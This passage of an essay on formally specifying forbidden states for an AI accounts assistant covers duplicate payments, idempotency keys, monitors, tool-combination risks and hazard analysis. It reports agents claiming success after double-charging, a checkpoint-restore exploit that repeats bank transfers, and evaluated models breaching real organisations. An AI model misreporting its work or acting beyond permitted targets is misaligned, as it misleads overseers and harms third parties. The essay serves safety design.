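D is a condition on the middle column, but the agent sees only the right-hand column. At the end, the agent's text looks exactly like the record of a failed attempt followed by a successful one, so it will honestly report that it paid the invoice once. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes this as a gap between the effect channel, through which a call changes the world, and the response channel, through which the agent learns what happened.

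A monitor has the same problem, because it also sits on the company's side of the network. Suppose it refuses a payment once its own copy of *settlements* is 1. If it raises the count when a confirmation arrives, the count is still 0 after the timeout, and it allows the second payment. If it raises the count when the request goes out, it blocks the retry even when the first request never reached the bank, and the invoice stays unpaid. The monitor needs a third value, "unknown", and a rule for handling it.

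*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how agents handle this situation. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email, a ticket system and a database, and injected faults into selected calls. A hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect, so the scoring didn't depend on what the agent reported. Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs, some in a minimal agent loop and some in three production agent programs. Any excess execution counted as a duplicate, including a double charge that the agent later refunded. In one set of 1,279 runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent, and in 80 percent it also listed no action as uncertain.

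A duplicate can occur without any mistake by the agent, because many programs that call outside services automatically resend a request after a timeout without reporting the repeat to the model. In Li's test of a layer that retried up to three times in this way, the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested plain retrying with two small open models on tasks where the action succeeded but the confirmation was lost. The agents duplicated 60 percent of subscription renewals and 35 percent of wire transfers.

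### Why checking first is not always enough

The natural remedy is to call *check payment status* before paying again. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built this into a wrapper around each tool. After an ambiguous error, the wrapper waits, then checks whether the intended result already exists. It reports success if the result exists, resends the request if it doesn't, and waits and checks again if the check is inconclusive.

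A test of 300 runs with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, compared the wrapper with plain retrying on two simulated tasks: activating a customer account, which includes sending a welcome message, and recording an invoice. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper reduced duplicates from 72 to 20 percent on the first task and from 76 to 20 percent on the second. In a separate comparison, a version that checked but never retried produced fewer duplicates than the full wrapper, about 20 percent versus 28 percent, because each retry risks misjudging what happened on the first attempt.

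A check also has to recognise the right payment. If the assistant searches the bank's list for "€900 to this supplier", it may find last month's payment and conclude that it has already made the current one. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the same problem for an agent looking for its own earlier code submission. A search by title can return a colleague's draft, so the agent should search for a marker that it wrote into its submission. For a payment, that marker can go in the reference line.

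Checking for an earlier payment before retrying doesn't always prevent a double payment, because after a timeout the original request may still be in a queue. The agent checks, finds nothing and pays again, and then the first request goes through. In Li's experiments, when the action had already taken effect and only the confirmation was missing, the six frontier models duplicated it in 0.5 percent of runs, because they almost always checked first. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18 percent. When the original request was still on its way, the same frontier models produced duplicates in 56 percent of runs.

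Better models can't fully solve this, and Li proves why. Imagine two situations. In one, the first request has vanished. In the other, it is delayed by a time δ. Suppose an agent without any further safeguard always gets the invoice paid in the first situation, within some time T of the timeout. It can only do that by sending a second request before T. If reads of the bank's records lag by λ, then for any delay

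δ > T + λ

the agent sees exactly the same things in both situations until it has sent that second request. It therefore sends it in both, and in the second situation the delayed original pays the invoice again. Once both requests are on their way, the ledger may still show nothing wrong, though the double payment is already certain, so a monitor has to act earlier than D itself suggests.

An agent that never resends a payment stays out of D but may leave the invoice unpaid. If the delay has a known limit, the agent can instead wait past that limit and check before retrying. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a policy that waited 120 seconds and then checked before any retry reached 99 percent exactly-once success. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour reached only 84 percent, and the average run took 50 minutes.

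All 123 agents that chose on their own to wait at least a minute before resending produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose records update late, and they waited for the documented lag, counted from the error. That wait can be too short, because an email sent 90 seconds after the request, in a folder that lags by two minutes, becomes visible only after 210 seconds. Li found fewer duplicates where no check was possible (13 percent) than where the agent could check (28 to 31 percent). When no check was possible, frontier models asked a human operator in 87 percent of the faulty cases.

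A guard can also discourage this caution. One of Li's conditions added a guard that announced it would check before any identical retry. With the guard on, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator about delayed requests in 3 percent of cases, down from 12 percent. Its duplicates rose from 50 to 71 percent because the guard couldn't detect delayed requests either.

These figures come from the main experiment, where every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent on faults that a check could resolve, and from 58 to 71 percent on delayed requests. The first increase came mostly from the weaker models.

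### Idempotency keys

A better solution moves the decision to the service that executes the payment. The caller attaches an identifier, called an idempotency key, to the request and sends the same identifier with every retry. The service performs the action for a given key at most once. If the key comes in again, it returns the stored result of the first attempt. ("Idempotent" describes an operation that has the same effect whether it runs once or several times.)

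In guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the service looks up the key in a store of past results before it executes anything. If it finds a successful result, it returns that result. Otherwise, it runs the operation and records the outcome. The store must accept only one record per key, so that two retries arriving together can't both create one. Old records expire so that the store doesn't grow forever.

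With a key, the agent no longer needs to know whether an earlier request took effect. In Li's second proof, every copy of the request carries the same key, so at most one has an effect, and resending until a confirmation arrives ensures that at least one does. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) lists the possible cases for an agent whose request timed out and whose search then found nothing. Applied to payments, its scoring gives the following number of payments in each case.

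| Next step | First request failed for good | First request still on its way | First request succeeded, records not yet updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

They turn this into a rule for when a retry is justified. Let W be the set of situations that fit everything the agent has seen:

retry allowed ⇔ the key protects it, or in every w ∈ W the first attempt has ended without effect

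An agent that retries without a key and happens to be in the first column pays correctly, but Liu and colleagues still mark the decision as unjustified because the same retry would have paid twice in the other two columns. This rule is more useful to a specifier than D alone because it relies only on what the monitor can observe, while D classifies a state of the ledger, which the monitor can't fully observe.

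Li measured the effect of keys by changing only the services. Only billing and one social network accepted keys in the original version, while every write that could create a duplicate accepted one in the changed version. Across four models, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. They fell from 61 to 9 percent for delayed requests and from 74 to 7 percent for redelivery, where the network delivers one successful request twice. Redelivery produces no error message, so only a key sent with the first request can help.

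The overall rates combine emails, posts, tickets and charges, so 28 percent is not an estimate for payments alone. Charges accepted keys even in the original version, and frontier models duplicated writes of that kind in 1.5 percent of the runs where Li injected a fault that could cause a duplicate. That figure is closer to the rate for an accounts assistant whose bank accepts keys, though most real payments meet no fault. Attaching keys achieves nothing if the bank ignores them. In tests by Sah and colleagues, keys reduced duplicate renewals and transfers to zero, but every retry still caused a duplicate on five other tasks whose services didn't support keys.

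The remaining failures occurred when agents didn't use the same key for every attempt. Li counted 432 retries of delayed requests in which the agent reused its original key, and none caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68 percent of these caused duplicates. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. This agrees with IdempotencyBench, a benchmark that Sanjana Gopnal Swamy published in 2026. As Li describes it, IdempotencyBench compares several ways of retrying against a hidden ledger and concludes that exactly-once behaviour depends on the software that executes the calls, not on the prompt. Its results come from scripted agents, so they show the effects of each way of retrying, but not how often a language model would choose it.

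Models can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key, stated the rules for using it, and added a second, invalid key to the prompt. Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when they labelled the invalid one "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they labelled it "Candidate recovery key". In 11 of those 40, it retried with the invalid key. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The tasks were software chores such as filing an issue, but a model could make the same mistake with a payment. This is a good reason to have ordinary software, rather than the model, choose and attach the key.

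### What the key should be made from

Software that attaches keys needs a rule for computing them. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues use this one:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A hash function turns its inputs into a short string that is always the same for equal inputs and almost certainly different for different ones. The payload is the content of the request, and the timestamp bucket is the current time rounded down to the start of an interval. The length of the interval isn't specified, so we'll assume ten minutes.

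Suppose the assistant pays €900 at 10:09:50, the bank executes the payment, and the confirmation gets lost. At 10:10:05 the assistant calls *pay* again. The first call falls in the bucket that began at 10:00 and the second in the one that began at 10:10, so their hashes differ and the bank treats the second call as a new payment. The published wrapper avoids this in its own retries because it computes the key once and reuses it. A double payment can still occur if the model repeats the call after the wrapper stops retrying, or if the program restarts and recomputes the key. If the first call comes at a random moment, a retry 15 seconds later has a 15/600, or 2.5 percent, chance of falling in a new bucket.

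A longer bucket makes that rarer but the opposite failure more likely. Suppose the bank's interface takes only an account number and an amount, and the company owes the same supplier €900 for each of two deliveries. The assistant pays the first invoice at 10:02 and the second at 10:06. All four inputs match, so both requests get the same key. The bank returns the first confirmation and moves no more money. The assistant records both invoices as paid, but the supplier is still owed €900. The state is outside D, but the assistant has broken the requirement to pay every valid invoice, and nothing in the assistant's text shows the error.

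No bucket length avoids both failures, because the time of a request doesn't determine which debt it settles. Adding the invoice number to the payload would separate the two deliveries. Even then, the payload would change if the model phrased a free-text reference differently on the second attempt, and the agent_id would change if a second agent picked up the same invoice. AWS recommends that an agent handing work to another pass on its own key or a value computed from it.

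For the accounts assistant, the definition of D already contains the right ingredient:

k = hash(obligation, n)

Here n starts at 1 and increases only when the ledger shows that the supplier has refunded the previous payment. A retry gets the same key regardless of the time of day, the agent or the wording. Each instalment and each of the two deliveries is a separate obligation with its own key. A payment after a refund also gets a new key, because n has increased. Invoices 881 and R-881 get the same key only if the company's records have matched them, so the key depends on the company identifying the debt correctly.

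Keys also expire, after 24 hours in the rules that Liu and colleagues gave their models. If R-881 arrives three weeks after 881, the bank no longer has a record of the key and will pay again, even though the assistant computes the key correctly. But by then the first payment is visible in the ledger, so the condition *paid − refunded > owed* can catch the second before it goes out. The specification therefore needs the key for the minutes or hours when nobody can be sure what the ledger will show, and the check on the total for afterwards.

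### Paying again after a restore

Many agent programs save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state that they can return to after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's state but doesn't undo payments at the bank. If the program saved the checkpoint just before a payment, the restored agent has no record of having paid and pays again.

A key should prevent double payment, but only if the agent sends the same key when it retries. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob with a randomly generated reference, which the bank uses to recognise duplicates. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt. The service returns a malformed answer that crashes the agent, and the program restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. An ordinary program could be built to send an identical request, but the language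 model writes a new reference, so the bank doesn't recognise the duplicate and Bob receives another $500. He can repeat the trick, and every transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records because each has its own reference.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code's restore function, the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without one did. Ten runs of one model can't give a general rate, but the duplicate requires only that the model generate a different random string the second time, as it normally would. They also found reports of repeated tool calls and similar side effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, none of which guaranteed that a call would take effect exactly once. Wu, Li and colleagues (*Safe to Resume?*, 2026) likewise got an invoice-paying agent to pay twice on a single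 approval after a restore. There is little research on recovery. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. If the call has the same purpose as a logged one, the agent gets the old result and the call doesn't run. If the purpose differs, the call waits until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. They haven't implemented this, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be fooled by an attacker.

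Payments require less of such a judgment. If software computes the key from the obligation, the restored assistant's request carries the same key as the original request, whatever reference the model writes. The bank then either returns the original confirmation or, under rules like those in Li's billing service, rejects the request because its other details have changed. This works only while the bank keeps the key on record. If someone rewinds the assistant to last week's checkpoint, the software has to read the current totals from the ledger before it allows any payment, because the totals saved in the checkpoint are a week old.

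## Why is it hard to list all the dangerous states?

E and D each needed several corrections, even though both dangers were obvious from the start. A complete specification would also have to cover dangers that nobody has thought of. This is hard for four reasons: tools that are harmless alone can cause harm when combined, the state leaves out facts that turn out to matter, some conditions have no exact test, and the same result can be right or wrong depending on what the user authorised.

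### Harmless tools, harmful combinations

An agent can leak data by looking up a supplier and then sending an email, though neither action is harmful by itself. Someone who checks the tools one at a time will therefore approve all of them.

Checking sequences of calls instead soon becomes unmanageable, because k tools give kⁿ sequences of n calls. The accounts assistant's five tools give 25 sequences of two calls and 9,765,625 sequences of ten. Adding the tool that cancels payments raises the number of ten-call sequences to about 60 million. These figures count only which tool runs at each step, but each email can also contain any text and go to any address. The risky sequences are also hard to pick out. A lookup comes before an email in only one of the 25 two-call sequences, but in 62 percent of the ten-call sequences, and many of those would be harmless because the email contains nothing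 from the record.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how common such combinations are among "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give a coding agent new abilities. They collected 1,520 skills from a public registry called ClawHub and used text patterns to detect which of eight capabilities each one had. They then defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files together with sending data over the network. Each of 651 skills had no forbidden combination on its own, but 22.25 percent of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills did.

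Most of these matches were false alarms. Two language models and a human reviewer examined a sample of 200, from which an estimated 18.2 percent of all matches were real risks (95 percent interval, 11.3 to 27.4). On that estimate, at most about 7 percent of the pairs were risky. Checking pairs would also miss any risk that requires three skills together, and 651 skills form 45.8 million triples.

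An agent with a risky combination of skills will not necessarily use it. The skills determine which states the agent can reach, but whether it enters them depends on the model. When the researchers directly asked models to download and run a file, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the tool call in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control that changed only which skills were installed, compliance was highest with no skills installed.

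*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe alone but unsafe together. The smallest case involves two harmless capabilities and a forbidden one that becomes available when both harmless ones are present. If each agent has one of the harmless capabilities, neither can reach the forbidden one alone, but together they can. Approving components one by one therefore gives no formal guarantee that the system they form is safe.

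### A fact that the state leaves out

Suppose a thief takes over the mailbox of a supplier's bookkeeper. The address is still on the company's approved list, and the assistant emails the supplier's bank details to it, as it has done before. The twelve-state model represents this email and an ordinary one to the real bookkeeper as the same state, with *holds* set to yes and *leaked* set to no. If the specifier puts that state in F, the monitor blocks routine emails, but if the specifier leaves it out, the monitor misses the leak.

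Write α(x) for the state that the abstraction assigns to a real situation x. If x is harmless, another situation y is harmful, and

α(x) = α(y)

then no choice of F classifies both correctly. Only another variable can separate them, such as whether the supplier has recently confirmed by phone that it still controls the address. But somebody has to realise that the fact matters before there is a reason to track it. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, where the missing fact was whether a target was real, since the prompt had described a simulation without internet access.

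### Conditions without an exact test

Someone specifying a dangerous state may know which fact matters and still have no reliable way to determine it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. Its user adds an event called "STD treatment appointment", which overlaps with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to the colleagues discloses the appointment. No attacker is involved. A filter that looks for account numbers and home addresses would let the email through, because only its meaning makes it sensitive. A language model that reads each message might catch the disclosure, but it could also miss the hint in a vaguer title or block a message that reveals nothing.

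People disagree about the concepts themselves, so better reading would not settle every case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls "harm" a vague predicate because in borderline cases it is controversial whether anyone has been harmed.

For agents that can write and run programs, the obstacle is mathematical. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, start from some dangerous program p and count as dangerous every program that behaves the same way:

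Ext(p) = { q : q computes the same function as p }

This set is infinite, because anyone can add instructions to p that never run, so a list of forbidden program texts cannot cover it. Rice's theorem also rules out a general test for any non-trivial question about what programs compute, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program belongs to the set.

Franco and Gershenson then build an agent whose behaviour nobody can predict in general. It runs a harmless program p on an input x and, if p ever finishes, runs a dangerous program. Therefore:

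the agent is unsafe on x ⇔ p halts on x

No method can always predict correctly whether such agents are unsafe, because it could also be used to decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible. Every prediction algorithm is also always wrong about at least one agent, which runs the algorithm on its own description and does the opposite of the prediction.

These proofs assume unlimited time and memory. With finite limits, a computer can answer the question, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method solves it in reasonable time for every agent. The proofs also assume an agent that can run arbitrary programs, and none of the accounts assistant's five tools does that. The proofs rule out an exact test, but a monitor can still block every dangerous program by refusing to run any program, though it then blocks all the harmless ones too.

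### The missing authorisation

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent places the order anyway. The same order would have been correct under a different instruction, but the retailer can't tell the difference. Its system checks an access token, a digital permission that the user may have granted weeks earlier, and the token allows purchases in general. Only the company that provides the agent has the instruction not to buy. Each company's records can therefore be accurate even if none of them connects the charge to the task.

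The accounts assistant has the same gap. If it pays an invoice that the treasurer told it only to check, the state is in neither E nor D. The company needs a third forbidden set:

U = { s : some payment in s was outside every authorisation in force when it went out }

The state then has to contain the authorisations. In Luitel's shirt example, the agent's provider would translate the user's request into limits that software can check (search for 15 minutes, no purchase, no passing purchasing power to another agent). The user would approve these limits and the provider would sign them digitally. At checkout, the retailer would compare the purchase with the signed limits, and a reference number for the task would link the records of all the companies involved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already meets some of these requirements. The US standards institute NIST is working on the identity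 and permissions of agents, but its draft paper of February 2026 leaves for later agents from untrusted outside sources, which for a retailer include consumers' shopping agents.

Instructions can be translated into limits incorrectly. "Do not buy it" is easy to translate, but "pay the usual suppliers" doesn't specify which suppliers are usual or whether an unusually large bill still counts. Someone also has to decide whose permission matters because, as Franco and Gershenson remark, Alice may consider a program safe if it damages Bob but not her.

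### The argument from incompleteness

Together these difficulties support a sceptical argument about the whole method:

1. A specification protects only against the dangers it names.
2. Nobody can name all the dangers of an open environment, where new people, data and software keep turning up.
3. So a specification cannot make an agent safe in an open environment.

The conclusion follows only if "safe" means safe from everything. A company still benefits from an assistant that cannot pay an invoice twice, even if other things can go wrong. The argument is against inferring that an agent is safe because it cannot enter F.

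*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version of this problem in the design of rewards. A robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, since the reward depends only on the box. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to find and penalise every such disruption. Amodei and colleagues call such disruptions negative side effects. They connect them to the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes raised in 1969 when they asked how to describe an action without stating everything it leaves unchanged.

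The robot gets more reward for taking the shortest path, so it has an incentive to cause any damage along that path that its reward doesn't penalize. The accounts assistant has no such incentive to leak a record, but an attacker who writes poisoned invoices gains from the leak and will deliberately look for dangerous states that the list omits.

A more recent version appears in the debate about "guaranteed safe AI", a programme that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. The programme combines a world model that describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is extremely sceptical that such methods will give strong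 guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. One reason is that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, Dickson adds, software would struggle to obtain accurate enough data about the world. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, objects that the programme only moves the problem, because somebody must now show that the world model matches the world. The speaker would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong.

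Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. They write that specifications become harder to create as systems work in more open-ended settings, and that a measurable stand-in for harm can stop matching real harm once a capable system optimises for it. They rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. A level 7 specification would encode everything that humans might want in all contexts, while E and D belong at about level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties. They reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit, and that most strategies need some formal statement of what the system should do. This is a fair reply to someone proposing a rival method, but it shows only that the rival method has the same problem.

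They also suggest including the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to 90 percent after 100 steps and 37 percent after 1,000. Using the formula requires an estimate of ε, and making one takes the kind of knowledge about the world that Dickson considers out of reach.

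### Conditions instead of lists

Because E and D are conditions, they cover emails and invoices that nobody has written yet, after any sequence of calls. Similarly, ten forbidden combinations are enough to check a set of installed skills of any size, and Wang, Qian and colleagues' checker does this in under a millisecond per installation. Specifying dangerous states is therefore feasible despite the millions of possible sequences, because a specifier has to name kinds of harm, which are far fewer than states.

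Someone still has to think of each kind of harm. Wang, Qian and colleagues stress that the 651 skills are "safe" only in the sense that none of them matches any of ten patterns. A new kind of harm would need an eleventh pattern. A list of kinds also reflects its author's purpose. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, sorts attackers' goals into seven groups. Data exfiltration is the first, but a double payment caused by a lost confirmation fits none of them, because nobody intended it.

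Some researchers have tried to cover all kinds of harm with a single condition that penalises change itself. Amodei and colleagues describe problems with several versions of this penalty. If it grows with the distance between the present state and the starting state, the agent will also resist changes that other people make. Comparing the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing avoids this problem, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer measures change, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing. Penalising the agent's influence over its surroundings does not work well either, because the agent could smash a vase to remove its option of breaking it later.

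Later work narrowed the problem but did not solve it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a box-pushing puzzle that tests whether an agent avoids irreversible changes its task does not require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) separates choosing a baseline from choosing how to measure deviation from it, and does not claim to be a complete solution. According to the survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), methods in this field generally target effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical.

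For payments, a general penalty on change cannot distinguish a correct payment from a duplicate, because both move €900 and are about equally hard to reverse. Distinguishing them requires including what the company owes, but then the penalty is no longer general and the specifier is again defining D. Premise 2 can be misread as saying that naming dangerous states means listing each one, and conditions correct that misreading. Both premises still hold. The specification protects against the kinds of harm it names, and nobody knows whether it names them all.

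### Permitting instead of forbidding

A blocklist specifies what the agent may not do and permits everything else. An allowlist permits only what it lists, so F becomes everything outside the permitted set. Suppose the company's blocklist consists of E and D, and its allowlist permits payments only into bank accounts that a clerk has verified and emails only to approved addresses.

| The assistant tries to | Blocklist | Allowlist | Right answer |
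|---|---|---|---|
| email a supplier's record to an unknown address | deny | deny | deny |
| pay an invoice into a new account number that arrived by email | allow | deny | deny |
| ask a new supplier about delivery times | allow | deny | allow |
| email bank details to an approved address that a thief controls | allow | allow | deny |

The second row shows the appeal of an allowlist, which stops a common kind of fraud without anyone having to anticipate it. Premise 1 is therefore false as stated. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that a model's safety training covers a finite set of examples, while a list of permitted tools is designed to work in situations the training never included. They also claim that people can see when a formal rule has been violated and fix it within hours, whereas failures of trained behaviour give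 no visible sign.

A list of permitted tools would not prevent a leak or a double payment, because the assistant needs *send email* and *pay* for its job. The list also has to cover recipients, accounts and amounts. A violation is visible only to someone who checks the right record, because the agent may not report it. In Li's experiments, agents usually reported success after a duplicate.

The last row of the table shows the limit of an allowlist, which can deny an action only on the basis of facts in the state. The thief has changed none of those facts. Premise 1 therefore still holds in a weaker form, namely that a specification protects only against dangers that affect something it tracks. Premise 2 is unaffected. The third row shows the drawback of an allowlist, which is that the assistant cannot ask a harmless question until somebody extends the list.

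Doshi and colleagues combine the two approaches to reduce that drawback. Their calendar agent has a blocklist (no private data in emails), an allowlist (the first notice to each attendee after a change needs no approval) and a list of doubtful actions that the user must confirm. They add a "mustlist" of required actions, such as notifying every attendee when a meeting moves. Without it, an agent could satisfy the policy by sending nothing, and attendees would turn up at the wrong time.

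### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

A specification can also put every unrecognised situation in F, so that the agent stops or asks when it meets one. One reason for such caution, given by Amodei and colleagues, is that the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to make it worse than better. They suggest an agent that is uncertain about its reward and therefore avoids large effects. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points to inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as incomplete and avoids side effects "to some degree".

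Software can apply the same idea without changing the model. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools label their data as personal, not personal or "unsure", and that the system ask the user when the label is "unsure". Dalrymple and colleagues want self-driving cars to have monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold on the road and take a backup action if they don't.

This deals with premise 2 more directly than an allowlist of actions does, because the specifier describes what is normal and does not have to imagine what could go wrong. But it works only if the danger looks unusual, and the bookkeeper's mailbox looks the same after the theft as before. Attackers also have good reason to imitate ordinary business.

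Stopping can also cause problems. An assistant that halts after cancelling a faulty payment but before issuing the corrected one leaves the supplier unpaid. Asking the user avoids this, but Doshi and colleagues warn that people who get too many confirmation requests become used to them and tire of them. Asking gives no protection if the treasurer approves every request without reading it.

### Confining the agent to a narrow task

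The remaining reply is that the environment does not have to be open. Doshi and colleagues study agents built for one task because a general-purpose agent's wide scope makes it hard to say precisely what safety requires. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise expect that specialised services will often allow a context-specific definition of safety, while general assistants may need a broad definition of harm. They add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, one can define safe driving for a car without being able to say exactly what its camera software should recognise.

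The company could split the accounts assistant into two agents. One would pay invoices and have no email tool. The other would write to suppliers but have no way to look up their records, so it could not leak any records it was not given. Neither agent could run programs, so the undecidability proofs would not apply to them.

The separation must also hold when the two agents are considered together. If the paying agent saves its notes in a folder that the writing agent reads, the two can together do what neither could do alone. Limiting an agent's tools also does not limit its inputs, since anyone can still send an invoice. The calendar agent had only three tools and still disclosed a medical appointment, but having so few tools let Doshi and colleagues state the danger precisely enough for a program to search for it. Splitting the work also means that the company gives up an agent that could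 handle the whole job, and somebody has to do the tasks that neither agent covers. Doshi and colleagues accept that some high-stakes settings may be unsuitable for agents altogether.

Confinement weakens premise 2 more than any other reply, but premise 1 still applies to whatever the specifier wrote. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues think it will soon be feasible to build a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Even for a machine with such a narrow function, the proof would not cover a pathogen missing from the list.

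## How are dangerous states found and turned into formal rules?

Data exfiltration (E) and double payment (D) are obvious dangers for an assistant that handles supplier records and payments. A specifier can find less obvious ones by working backwards from the people who might be harmed, or by starting from the company's written policies. Both methods produce descriptions in ordinary language, which someone then has to translate into conditions that software can check.

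### Working backwards from losses

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method that engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. The analyst first lists losses, which are outcomes that the people involved refuse to accept, and then looks for hazards. The 2018 handbook by Leveson and John Thomas defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable enough, so the hazards an analyst finds are members of the forbidden set.

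The company can control a hazard better than a loss. Once a supplier's bank details are in a stranger's mailbox, whether anyone loses money depends on the stranger. E therefore describes who has the data, not what the stranger does with it.

Next, the analyst takes each command the system can give and considers four ways it could cause a hazard. The command may be missing, it may come when it should not, it may come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it may last too long or stop too soon. The last way applies to commands with a duration, such as braking. For the assistant's *pay* tool, a missing payment leaves a supplier unpaid, a payment into a forged account goes to a thief, and a second payment before the first one shows up in the ledger leads to D. These hazards can arise even when every part works correctly, as the calendar and the email tool did when the calendar agent in the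 previous section revealed its user's medical appointment.

### From stakeholders to specifications

Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to AI agents and used the calendar agent as their example. They start with everyone the agent affects, which includes the user and also the colleagues who attend the user's meetings. For each group they write down what it values, then turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so disclosure is a loss. The colleagues value timely notice, so it is a loss if they learn too late that a meeting has moved. The analyst then works out which behaviours could cause each loss, decides which losses are serious enough to address, and writes a requirement for each of those. The last step turns requirements into specifications:

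| Requirement for people | Specification for software |
|---|---|
| Notices contain only the event's essential details, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | An event's details are private to everyone who does not attend it, anything derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient |
| After changing an event, the agent promptly notifies everyone who attends | One email to each attendee directly follows every change |

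The first specification relies on who attends each event, which the calendar already records, so software doesn't have to recognise that "STD treatment appointment" is sensitive. The colleagues are not attending that appointment, so its title must be kept from them. But the agent reads the whole calendar before it moves a meeting, so on a strict reading everything it writes afterwards derives from the appointment. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could block all email once the agent has listed the events, while a less cautious one could hide unrelated events from the model before it writes, or allow emails that follow an approved template.

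The second specification replaces "promptly" with "directly", which software can test, but an empty email would pass that test. The two specifications can also conflict, because blocking an email leaves an attendee without notice. The user then has to decide.

The finished rules fall into the four tiers already described for the calendar agent. For the accounts assistant, they could look like this:

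| Tier | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The monitor always refuses | Sending a supplier's record to someone who may not read it |
| Require | A certain step has to follow | Checking the payment's status after a timeout |
| Allow | The call runs without a question to anyone | Paying a matched invoice into a verified account |
| Confirm | A person decides | Paying into an account number that has changed |

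To apply such rules, the monitor needs information about what each tool does and what kind of data it returns. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing and calling tools. Under MCP, a tool's provider can add a few optional hints, and agents should treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues want to require at least three labels for each tool: its capabilities (such as reading, writing or executing), the confidentiality of its data, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. One rule could then stop private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, including tools that the company installs later.

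The design depends on accurate labels, and a malicious provider could label a tool "read-only" when it also uploads files. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, and suggest that it use other tools only if they come from trusted vendors or someone has certified their labels. They tested the design in a small formal model but had not yet built a monitor that uses it when they published.

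### A hazard that the assistant's tools do not suggest

Applying the same steps to the accounts assistant leads to E and D, and to a hazard not yet discussed.

| Who is affected | What they value | Loss | Behaviour that could cause it | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Confidential prices and bank details | A rival or a thief uses them | Emailing a record to the wrong address | E |
| The company's owners | The company's money | The company pays €900 that it does not owe | Repeating a payment after a timeout | D |
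| Employees | Wages on time | Wages arrive late | Paying every invoice on the day it comes in | C |

C = { s : the company's bank balance in s is lower than the wages due this month }

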